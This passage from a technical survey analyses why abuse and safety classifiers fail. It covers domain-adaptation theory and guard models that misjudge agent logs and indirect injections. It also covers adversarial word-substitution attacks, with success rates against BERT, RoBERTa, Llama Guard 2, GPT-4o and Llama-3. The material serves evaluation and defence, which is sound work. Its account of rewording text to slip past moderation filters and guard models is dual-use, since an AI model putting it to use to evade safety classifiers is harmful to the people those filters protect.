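Sim and Park explain this by measuring how far apart the two classes lie, relative to the spread within each class. Along fitted boundaries, this separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 on the three hardest held-out benchmarks. Along the line between the class averages, it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. A fitted boundary uses any difference that helps on the training benchmarks, even one peculiar to them, while an average reflects only the broad difference between classes. This explanation fits the word-based results well but does not hold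 everywhere. Fomin's related method, which also uses class averages, was 5.8 points less accurate than his fitted classifier on held-out datasets, with the largest losses on indirect injections.

A classifier can fail when harmful content changes format, even if its purpose stays the same. For example, an attempt to obtain private data might appear as a direct request, an action in an AI agent's log, or a message between two agents (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *UNIGUARD*). Guard models trained on one of these formats often fail on the others, and they do so with high confidence. For every public guard model tested in *UNIGUARD*, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by more than 30 points on average on at least one unfamiliar format. Organisations that send only uncertain cases to human reviewers may therefore miss these errors.

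Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as longer conversations, agent logs and multi-agent logs. They trained a small guard model to classify every version correctly, to give versions of the same case similar internal features, and to lower its confidence when it did badly on other versions of the case. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, its F1 score rose by 45 points on average, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

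No other fix in this section produced as large a gain, but the starting point was unusually low. The gain was over 56 points on two of the three benchmarks, so the original model must have scored below 44 on both. Some of the improvement probably came from simply learning to read agent logs and written policies. Still, unlike Fomin's fixes, showing the model the same case in several formats gave it direct evidence of what can change while the correct label stays the same.

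## When can adaptation be guaranteed to work?

Fomin had labels for every dataset, so he could tell whether domain-adversarial training had helped or hurt on each one. The owner of a new forum has no labels to check against. Theorists have therefore looked for conditions that guarantee adaptation will work without target labels. Several sets of conditions are sufficient, but each includes an assumption about the target's labels that no one can confirm from unlabelled text.

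### An upper limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. It applies to every classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all filters that give each word a weight and add the weights up:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target texts that h gets wrong. The full theorem has another term, for estimating d from a limited sample of unlabelled texts, and this term shrinks as the sample grows. The source error is easy to measure. If a filter mislabels 8% of held-out comments from a football forum, ε_S(h) is about 0.08.

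The divergence d is twice the largest gap between how often two classifiers in H disagree on source texts and how often the same two disagree on target texts. Suppose two filters are identical except that one flags every comment containing "roast". They might disagree on 1% of football comments and 30% of comments on a cooking forum, so d is at least 0.58. The football labels give almost no evidence about which filter is right, yet the choice affects 30% of the cooking comments.

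The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on both domains:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If "sick" is an insult on one forum and praise on the other, a filter with one weight for "sick" will make mistakes on at least one of them, and those mistakes count towards λ. If the football filter has an error of 0.08 on its own forum, λ is 0.05 and half of d is 0.29, its error on the cooking forum is at most 0.08 + 0.29 + 0.05 = 0.42.

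The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ:

1. On target texts, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On source texts they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

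Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

A programmer can estimate a related divergence by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If it mislabels 10% of the texts from each domain, the estimate is 2 · (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Half of that is 0.8, so the bound would allow the football filter an error of 88% even with λ at zero. When Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues moved from Amazon reviews of books or DVDs to reviews of clothing, the divergence alone was well above one half, so the bound permitted more errors than guessing would make. Their estimate was also lower than the theorem's d, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers. The bound was still useful for comparisons, since more distant source categories led to more errors.

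### Why λ needs target labels

λ is the sum of two error rates, one of which is on the target, so measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treat λ as negligible for product reviews, reasoning that there is probably a classifier that works well for all products by giving positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights.

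That judgement is reasonable for reviews but less safe for abuse, where two groups of moderators may apply different rules. OpenAI's classifier and Perspective each scored higher on most categories of data labelled under its own definitions. If two sets of definitions give opposite labels to 10% of otherwise similar comments, any filter mislabels each of those comments under one set or the other, so λ is at least about 0.10.

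MTrick also relies on something like a small λ. If its table S, which links word clusters to classes, is the same in both domains, a classifier that uses clusters can do well in both. MTrick's assumption is weaker in one respect, because a word may belong to different clusters in different domains. Across the two forums, λ is large for a filter that gives "sick" a single weight, but may be small for one that first puts "sick" in the right cluster for each forum. But MTrick must estimate the target's clusters without labels, and a good fit to the word counts does not prove that they are right.

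Domain-adversarial training uses source labels to lower the first term of the bound and unlabelled text to lower the second. It does not control λ, which depends on the features and can grow as they change.

### Which assumptions are enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can avoid the need for a small λ if it has only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The paper considers three assumptions: a small divergence d, a small λ, and covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for any given text is the same in both domains.

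| Assumptions that hold | Is success guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, even with ordinary training on the source |
| Small divergence and covariate shift | No |
| Small λ and covariate shift | No |

The second row may be surprising, because covariate shift sounds like a strong assumption. The counterexample uses points on a line, which can stand for comments. Suppose a program gives every possible comment a position from 1 to 1,000, and a filter can only choose a cut-off and treat comments on either side differently. The old forum's comments occupy the odd positions and are all acceptable. The new forum's comments occupy the even positions and are all abusive. Any range of positions contains nearly the same share of each forum's comments, so d is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no comment appears on both forums and so none has two different labels. A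 filter trained on the old forum learns to accept everything, so it is wrong about every comment on the new one.

In a second version, the new forum's comments are all acceptable. The labelled source comments and unlabelled target comments are the same in both versions, so no method can distinguish them. Any filter it produces misclassifies each new comment in exactly one of the two versions. The filter's error rates in the two versions therefore add up to 1, and in at least one version it does no better than a coin toss.

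Real forums do not alternate like this, but they resemble the example in that long comments seldom recur word for word. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, so assuming that identical comments have identical labels does little to constrain the labels of new comments. It also does little to constrain MTrick's S, which concerns clusters rather than whole comments and can change even when every full comment keeps its correct label, as in the earlier example of quoted insults.

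### Why reweighting can help or do harm

The usual way to handle covariate shift is to give more weight to source texts that resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that this can make adaptation succeed on one task and fail on another, even though the available data look the same in both.

In a text version of their example, a filter scores each comment from 0 to 1 by how much insulting language it contains, and flags everything above a cut-off. The old forum's comments are spread evenly over the scores. Those below 0.7 are acceptable, those from 0.7 to 0.9 are abusive, and those above 0.9 are acceptable because they are lists of insults that members have copied out to report them. The best cut-off is 0.7, which wrongly flags only the top 10% of comments, while flagging nothing would miss the 20% that are abusive.

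All of the new forum's comments score above 0.9. Reweighting therefore ignores most of the old comments and trains on the reports, which teaches the filter to flag nothing. The result depends on what the new comments are:

| New forum's comments | Error of the original filter | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of abuse | 100% | 0% |
| Actual abuse | 0% | 100% |

λ is small in both cases (0.2 and 0.1), and the divergence is equally large. In this simple version, the second row breaks covariate shift, because comments with the same score have different labels on the two forums. The formal proof avoids this with the odd and even positions from the previous example, so that the two forums never share a comment. Covariate shift then holds in both rows, and the owner has no way to know which row applies without reading some of the new comments.

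### Perfectly aligned features and reversed labels

A network can reduce the divergence d by changing its features until source and target look alike. Zhao et al. (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* that doing so can make a solvable problem unsolvable.

In their counterexample each text is a single number x. Source texts are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target texts between 1 and 2. The correct labels are:

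- source: class 1 if x > −½, otherwise class 0
- target: class 1 if x < 3/2, otherwise class 0

One classifier gets everything right by assigning class 1 to all numbers between −½ and 3/2, so λ is 0. Now let the network add 1 to every source number and subtract 1 from every target number. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nothing can tell them apart. But a source text at −0.75, which belongs to class 0, has moved to 0.25, and so has a target text at 1.25, which belongs to class 1. The same conflict occurs at every point. In the source, class 1 is now the upper half of the range, and in the target it is the lower half. Every classifier that uses the new feature is therefore right in exactly one domain at each point, so

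ε_S + ε_T = 1

A classifier with no errors on the source gets every target text wrong. The bound still holds, but λ has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound now allows any target error rate.

Something similar could happen with the word "sick". Suppose half the comments on each forum contain it, and these are the abusive comments on the old forum but the friendly ones on the skateboarding forum. The full text contains clues to which meaning applies, such as the names of skateboarding tricks. Those clues also reveal the forum, so domain-adversarial training pushes the network to discard them. The network can keep a feature that records only whether "sick" occurs, because that feature is equally common on both forums, even though it indicates abuse on one and friendliness on the other.

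MTrick has the same weakness, as the earlier example of exchanged clusters and classes showed. In both cases, the wrong solution fits the unlabelled target text as well as the right one does.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' correct labelling rules. This term is zero under covariate shift. The bound is still consistent with the impossibility theorem because the proof compares h with the correct labelling rule, so the class used to measure the divergence must be rich enough to contain that rule. In the example with odd and even positions, the rule alternates from one position to the next. A class that could express it could also tell the two forums apart, so the divergence would be large.

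### When the class proportions differ

Aligned features cause another problem if abuse is more common in one domain than in the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that any classifier h working from features Z must satisfy

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ · [J(Y_S, Y_T) − J(Z_S, Z_T)]²

whenever the bracket is not negative. J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The first J compares the class proportions of the two domains, and the second compares their features. Perfect alignment makes the second J zero, which leaves the combined error with a lower limit that depends only on the proportions.

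With 20% abuse on the old forum and 2% on the new one, J(Y_S, Y_T) is about 0.26 and the combined error is at least 3.4%. This lower bound is not tight. In the counterexample above, each class makes up half the texts in each domain, so the bound is 0 even though the true combined error is 1.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler and stronger result for a classifier with perfect alignment and perfect source accuracy. Its target error is at least the difference between the source and target proportions of either class, which is 18% for these two forums. A filter with no errors on the old forum flags 20% of its comments. If the features have the same distribution on both forums, the filter also flags 20% of comments on the new one, where only 2% are abusive, so at least nine out of ten flags there are false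 alarms.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in a domain-adversarial network that classified digit images, using collections with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory, though further training can hurt for other reasons. The same effect may help explain why the domain critic lowered some of OpenAI's scores once production labels were used. Harmful texts are very rare in production traffic and probably much more common in public research datasets.

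### Matching each class separately

Both lower limits apply to methods that make the features look the same overall. An alternative is to require only that each class look the same, and let the proportions differ. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call this condition generalised label shift:

p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y) for every class y

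where z stands for the features. Ordinary label shift makes the same demand of the texts themselves, which is unrealistic when one forum discusses football and the other cooking. Under the generalised version, abusive comments can use different words as long as they have similar features.

Of these conditions, this one is closest to MTrick's shared table, S. When its columns are scaled to add up to 1, S gives the share of each cluster in each class, and MTrick requires those shares to be equal in source and target. Class proportions and the words in each cluster can differ between domains because each domain has its own G and F. Tachet des Combes and colleagues likewise suggest that using separate feature extractors for the two domains can make their condition easier to meet. Their condition is stricter than MTrick's in one way, because it covers the whole distribution of features within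 a class, while S records only average use.

If the condition holds, a filter keeps the same error rate on each class when it moves to a new domain. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the sum of its overall error rates on the two domains is then at most twice its highest per-class error rate on the source domain. For example, a filter that misses 20% of abusive comments and flags 5% of acceptable ones on the old forum does the same on the new one. Its overall error falls from 8% to 5.3% because acceptable comments, which it handles better, are more common on the new forum. But its precision falls from 80% to about 25%, so a bound on error does not ensure that the filter is useful.

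The condition also allows the owner to estimate the proportion of abuse without target labels. Suppose the filter flags 6.5% of comments on the new forum. If p is the unknown share of abusive comments, then

0.80 · p + 0.05 · (1 − p) = 0.065

which gives p = 2%. With more than two classes, the calculation becomes w = C⁻¹μ. Here C records how often the filter makes each prediction for each true class on the source, μ records how often it makes each prediction on the target, and w gives the ratio of target to source proportions for every class. In place of the inverse, which is numerically unstable, the method finds the non-negative weights that fit best.

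These weights can repair domain-adversarial training. The network uses them to match the source texts' class proportions to the target's, then aligns the features. On 100 tasks with mismatched proportions, this improved on the ordinary method by an average of 6.55%.

The estimate of p is wrong if the condition fails. Suppose members of the new forum quote insults more often, so the filter flags 8% of acceptable comments there. It would then flag about 9.4% of all comments, and the same equation would estimate the share of abuse at 5.9% instead of the true 2%. Matching the reweighted features also does not prove that the classes match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that it does if the feature space divides into regions that each contain a single class, with each class in the same region in both domains. Checking this condition requires target labels.

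### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating class proportions. Their method lets the features differ between domains, provided that no feature value is much more common in the target than in the source:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

With β = 0 this is exact alignment. A larger β allows the class proportions to change. The condition is one-sided because target features must fall where the source has labelled examples, but source features need not have a counterpart in the target.

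The required β depends on whether the abuse rate rises or falls. Suppose the features separate the two classes perfectly. When the filter moves from a forum with 20% abuse to one with 2%, abusive features become rarer and acceptable ones become 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 times as common, so a β of 0.225 is enough. Moving in the opposite direction makes abusive features ten times as common and requires a β of 9.

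A larger β weakens the guarantee, because the change in how common each feature is can raise the error by as much as β times the source error. A filter that accepts every comment has an error of 2% on the forum with 2% abuse and 20% on the forum with 20% abuse. The 18-point increase is exactly 9 × 2%. Training on a source where abuse is common is therefore safer than training on one where it is rare.

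Relaxed alignment does not prevent reversed labels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the features match exactly, so the condition holds for any β, yet a perfect source classifier gets every target text wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly control the part of the error that arises when the same features have different labels, and their guarantee needs further assumptions about the data. In MTrick's terms, relaxed alignment allows a different mix of classes in G but does not establish that S is shared.

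### When unlabelled target text provably helps

However, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings with covariate shift in which unlabelled target text provably reduces the need for labels. In these settings, the number of labelled source examples needed depends only on the complexity of the class of classifiers, as in ordinary learning, and most of the remaining data can be unlabelled target examples.

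The total amount of data needed can still be impractical. Ben-David and Urner prove that it grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word comments. Describing comments by a few word clusters greatly reduces the number of possible inputs but discards information, so covariate shift may no longer hold.

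Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that theories of adaptation have overemphasised hard but rare cases. They assume that the source, the target and the labelling rule are drawn jointly from a known probability distribution, and judge a method by its average error. After seeing the data, an ideal learner knows how probable each remaining labelling rule is. Its uncertainty about the target labels, measured as entropy, sets a lower limit on the error of any method.

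For the forums with odd and even positions, two labelling rules fit the data. If they are equally probable, the uncertainty is 1 bit per comment and no method can do better than a coin toss. If experience with similar forums makes one rule 95% probable, the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits, and choosing that rule gives an average error of 5%. Adaptation can therefore work most of the time even when nobody can guarantee it. But the 95% has to come from knowledge of other forums, and it offers little assurance if a writer deliberately picks the unlikely case.

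Another response, called testable learning with distribution shift, is to let the learner examine the unlabelled target sample and either return a classifier or reject the sample. Zhilin Zhao (2026) includes this approach in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory. Rejection is useful when the new texts are too different from the old ones for the source labels to be a guide. It cannot protect against reversed labels, because they leave the unlabelled sample unchanged.

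A few labelled target examples can resolve ambiguities that no amount of unlabelled text can. In the odd-and-even example, one labelled comment from the new forum is enough to show which version is true. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies this intermediate setting, in which the learner starts from several adapted classifiers and fine-tunes them on the labelled target examples. Choosing between finished classifiers also takes relatively few labels. With 500 randomly chosen, labelled comments, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that the measured error rates of five filters are all within about 7 percentage points of their true values.

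Source labels become less useful as target labels accumulate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to errors on labelled target texts and 1 − α to errors on source texts. Under an approximate version of their bound, it is best to use target labels alone once there are more than C/A² of them, however many source labels are available. Here C measures the complexity of the class of classifiers and A is the divergence. For filters with 1,600 word features and a divergence of 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled target texts.

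## How much accuracy is lost when text is deliberately reworded?

A few hundred labelled comments can show how well a filter works on a new forum, provided that later comments resemble them. They may not if writers reword their comments to get past the filter. Researchers measure the resulting loss of accuracy by altering correctly labelled texts until the classifier gets them wrong. In the best-known tests, this cut the accuracy of strong classifiers from about 95% to below 20%. Researchers disagree about how much of that drop is the classifier's error, because many of the alterations also changed the text's meaning.

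### What a rewording test measures

Researchers who test a classifier on reworded text have to state which changes they allow. A program can alter characters, as in a misspelling, replace, insert or delete words, or rephrase whole sentences. Most published figures are for word substitution. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) exclude character changes in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them.

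The test also has to specify what the rewording must preserve. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four possible requirements: the altered text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, shares most of its characters with the original, and does not look tampered with. Which of these matter depends on the attacker. For example, good grammar matters to someone hiding plagiarism but not to someone passing an illegal document to willing readers. But the correct label must always stay the same, because otherwise the classifier would be right to change its answer.

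Results also depend on what the attacker can observe. The most powerful attacker sees the classifier's internal parameters. Others see only its scores, or only the final label. *LBA* (2026) studies the label-only case where the attacker is allowed only a few queries.

Robust accuracy can be written as

(1/n) · Σᵢ min over x′ in B(xᵢ) of 1[h(x′) = yᵢ]

where B(xᵢ) contains text i and all its permitted rewordings, and 1[·] is 1 if the classifier h gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a single bad rewording makes the whole text count as a failure. Replacing the minimum with an average gives a different quantity, stability under random changes.

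Accuracy on random rewordings can be much higher than accuracy on worst-case rewordings. Suppose a comment has ten words and the test permits five replacements for each. Counting the original words, there are 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. If the filter mislabels one version in 10,000, it will almost certainly label a random version correctly, but about 6,000 versions will get past it. No program tries all 60 million, so a search can miss those 6,000. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better search may lower the measured figure.

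Some tests described as adversarial don't search for changes that fool the classifier. The text experiment in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies surface changes chosen in advance, so it measures stability under those changes. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures the drop in accuracy between ordinary texts and a ready-made set of altered ones. Texts in such a set are harder to classify than randomly changed ones, but they aren't tailored to the classifier being tested.

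Many papers report a success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack can alter so that the classifier gets them wrong. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered text) multiplied by one minus the success rate.

### Word substitution on news and reviews

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested four word-substitution attacks on two BERT classifiers, one that sorted AG News stories by topic and one that sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative. Each test used 1,000 texts. The limits below are similarity scores for pairs of words or sentences, where 1 is the highest possible score. The accuracy after each attack is calculated from the published success rates.

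| Program | Replacement words and limits | AG News: success rate | AG News: accuracy (clean 94.6%) | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: accuracy (clean 97.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Near neighbours in meaning; word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.88 | 85.0% | 14% | 90.5% | 9% |
| PWWS | Synonyms from a dictionary; no other limit | 65.0% | 33% | 92.2% | 8% |
| BERT-Attack | Words a language model finds likely in context; sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 19% | 93.5% | 6% |
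| BAE | Words a language model finds likely in context; sentence similarity at least 0.94 | 14.3% | 81% | 31.5% | 67% |

BERT's accuracy on unaltered text was about 95% or more on both tasks, so high clean accuracy does not protect a classifier against rewording. An attack's success depends heavily on how strictly its changes are limited. BERT-Attack and BAE both take their words from a language model, but BAE requires the reworded sentence to stay much more similar to the original and succeeds far less often.

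Hauser and colleagues also replaced 40% of the words in each text, apart from very common ones, with random words above the same similarity limit of 0.5. They did this eight times per text and added up BERT's outputs. Accuracy fell to 87.9% on AG News and 94.5% on Yelp. When TextFooler altered the training texts, it changed only 24% and 16% of the words on average. Adding up eight outputs cancels some errors but is unlikely to explain the difference of more than 70 points in accuracy between random substitution and TextFooler. Most substitutions have little effect on BERT's accuracy, but a search can find the few that reduce it sharply.

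On AG News, TextFooler may succeed because it mostly swapped words that BERT associated with the right topic for rare words that it associated with no particular topic. The median word it removed occurred 736 times in the training texts, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. The removed words were relatively most frequent in the correct class 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the inserted words, which is chance level with four topics. The other programs' replacements on AG News were relatively most frequent in the correct class even less often, as little as 9% of the time for BAE. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such changes defeated a classifier based on word counts. BERT reads words in context, yet it evidently still depends heavily on associations between single words and classes.

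Newer programs still reduce accuracy on these tasks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports substantial losses for BERT and two older kinds of network, and finds that the program it introduces causes larger losses by changing the text slightly more.

### Toxicity classifiers, and the parts responsible

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested classifiers closer to the filters that forums use. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw's comments and on ToxiGen, where the hate is implicit. Their attack had access to each classifier's parameters and replaced words in 7,400 texts per classifier.

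They report that the attacks reduced every classifier to less than 0.3% accuracy. But this figure covers only the texts on which the attack had succeeded, so it is close to zero by construction. The share of all texts that the attack altered successfully is more informative. It ranged from 33% to 69%:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, half-toxic test set | Texts altered successfully | Accuracy on those texts with one attention head switched off |
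|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 67.9% | 50.5% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 32.6% | 70.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 69.1% | 23.8% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 60.8% | 23.6% |

If every successful attack started from a correctly labelled text, the accuracy losses would be severe but far from total. The ToxiGen classifiers would still label 13% (BERT) and 25% (RoBERTa) of all the texts correctly. On Jigsaw, the figures would be 27% and 62%, compared with about 94% to 95% on a similar mix of unaltered, mostly harmless comments.

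The Jigsaw losses also come mostly from harmless comments being flagged as toxic after rewording, which does not help an abusive writer. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 comments, so at least 4,443 of those were harmless. A forum should care about these false alarms, but they do not show how often reworded abuse gets through.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga then looked for the parts of each network that made the attacks work. They examined attention heads, the components that determine which other words the network draws on when processing each word. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa they used have 144 heads each. They switched off one head at a time by replacing its output with zeros, and measured the change in the classifier's loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure answers. A head is useful for classification if switching it off raises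 the loss on ordinary text, and it contributed to the attack if switching it off lowers the loss on altered text.

In each network, one attention head stood out, and it was the same head on both datasets. Switching it off restored the correct label for 71% of the altered Jigsaw comments that RoBERTa had misclassified and about half of those that BERT had misclassified. Heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked as well on the other half, to within one percentage point.

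On Jigsaw, these heads mainly detect toxicity, so switching them off makes the classifier less likely to call any comment toxic. This corrects harmless comments that the attack caused to be flagged, but almost none of the toxic comments that it got past the classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different proportions of toxic comments, switching off the two most vulnerable heads in RoBERTa. Accuracy on altered texts rose by 87 points when 10% of comments were toxic, but by only 10 points when 90% were. Extending a straight line through the results gives almost no gain for toxic comments alone, and the same is true of BERT. Switching off the heads also reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered text, by less than 2 points when 10% of comments were toxic and by 37 points when 90% were.

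The ToxiGen results are more encouraging in this respect, because the gain was still 16 points for BERT and 38 for RoBERTa when 90% of the texts were toxic. No single head was as important for ordinary classification on ToxiGen, which suggests that detecting subtle hostility involves more of the network. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared these changes with retraining, and which worked better depended on the dataset.

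They extended the work to Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's guard model with 8 billion parameters, which labelled 69.2% of unaltered ToxiGen texts correctly. Texts altered to defeat the ToxiGen versions of BERT and RoBERTa misled it in only 8% to 15% of cases, while a search for alterations that mislead Llama Guard 2 itself reportedly succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 texts. Testing a model only on texts altered to defeat other models can therefore greatly understate its vulnerability to a targeted search. The exact 80.5% figure is doubtful, though, because at 69.2% accuracy the model would have labelled only about 1,380 of the 2,000 texts correctly before any alteration. The 1,609 reported successes therefore probably include texts that it already got wrong.

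In Llama Guard 2, the ten heads most useful for ordinary text did not overlap with the ten that most helped the attack. Most of the latter were in the first two of the model's 32 layers, compared with layer 9 of 12 in BERT and layer 6 of 12 in RoBERTa. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that the weak point moves closer to the input as models grow. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of layers and are nearly the same size.

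### Language models asked to classify

Rewording can fool prompted language models, even though they have no labelled source texts to learn shortcuts from. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They report that their stronger method succeeded 47% to 97% of the time against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama. An older method, which applies the same fixed instructions to every text, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts with either model.

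These models seem hard to mislead with generic changes but much easier to mislead with changes tailored to the particular text. BERT shows the same contrast between random and chosen substitutions. The two 2024 models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

All of these figures count an altered text as the classifier's error if it passes the test's own limits. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, supported this approach with a small human check. Readers' labels for 100 altered film reviews matched the original labels in 92% of cases. Agreement was 85% for 100 altered sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) found 77% agreement on news topics and 84% on a similar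 sentence-pair task.

Morris and colleagues argued that earlier studies were wrong to test whether meaning was preserved by asking readers how similar two passages were. Readers may give a high score to passages that differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. So they asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum for a valid change. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of another substitution program averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

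Hauser and colleagues went further and showed readers each substitution separately. They counted it as valid if its average rating was at least 5 on a 7-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. To estimate how many successful attacks contained only valid substitutions, they calculated

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of altered texts with i substitutions and q is the share of substitutions that are valid. For TextFooler, q was 0.24, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has 5.8%, and one with three has 1.4%. Averaged over texts of all kinds, only about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid. For BAE, the figure was about 1%.

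This calculation treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think it overstates validity, since several small changes together disturb the meaning more than each does alone. But it could also understate validity if good substitutions tend to occur in the same texts, because more texts would then consist entirely of good ones than the formula implies.

A more basic difficulty is that a change of meaning need not change the correct label. If a program replaces "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" in a restaurant review, the meaning changes but the opinion doesn't. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the label directly by asking 378 people to judge reviews from three collections, some of which nine programs had altered to mislead DistilBERT. Readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals.

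| Program | Single substitutions that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews that readers label correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the programs in the same order but support different conclusions about TextFooler. Readers gave its altered reviews the correct label almost as often as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. Most of the classifier errors it caused on reviews were therefore real errors about the reviewer's opinion, even though few of its texts preserved the full meaning. Readers labeled BAE's altered reviews correctly little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. BAE had the stricter limit on sentence similarity, so a high similarity score for the whole sentence does not ensure that the reworded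 text keeps its original label. Limiting the number of changed words may not help either, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between that number and whether readers gave the correct label.

Readers also mislabel some ordinary reviews, so the 71.9% needs adjusting. The adjustment assumes that readers are as accurate on altered reviews that keep their original opinion as they are on ordinary reviews. If all the other altered reviews express the opposite opinion, about 78% of altered reviews keep the original one. If the others are ambiguous and readers have to guess, the share is about 56%. On this evidence, about 22% to 44% of the measured successes across the nine programs were not errors by the classifier.

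### Texts that look wrong

Many altered texts keep their label but read oddly. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer had changed 60% of the altered reviews, compared with 21% of the originals. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people, too, introduce grammatical errors when they substitute words to mislead a classifier, and did so in about a third of the texts tested.

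An abusive comment reworded into clumsy English is still abusive, so a filter that accepts it has made an error, whereas accepting it would be correct if the rewording had removed the abuse. Naturalness matters if the attack must also deceive a person, as a phishing email must, or if moderators read every comment before it appears. For an automatic filter on a forum, leaving unnatural texts out of the evaluation would understate the risk, because the target of an insult will understand it even if the wording is odd.

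Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. In *LBA*, GPT-4o scored film reviews altered by four earlier programs at 61% to 66% for preserving the meaning and 28% to 34% for fluency. This makes checking cheap, but GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, as it labelled only 91.5% of the original reviews correctly.

### What remains under tighter limits

Morris and colleagues tested how much loss remains without the invalid cases by tightening TextFooler's limits and running the attack again. They chose the new limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews, from 86.6% to 10.6% on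 single sentences from film reviews, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two limits, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87% across five datasets. A more thorough search raised success on the film-review sentences only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while using about 160 times as many queries.

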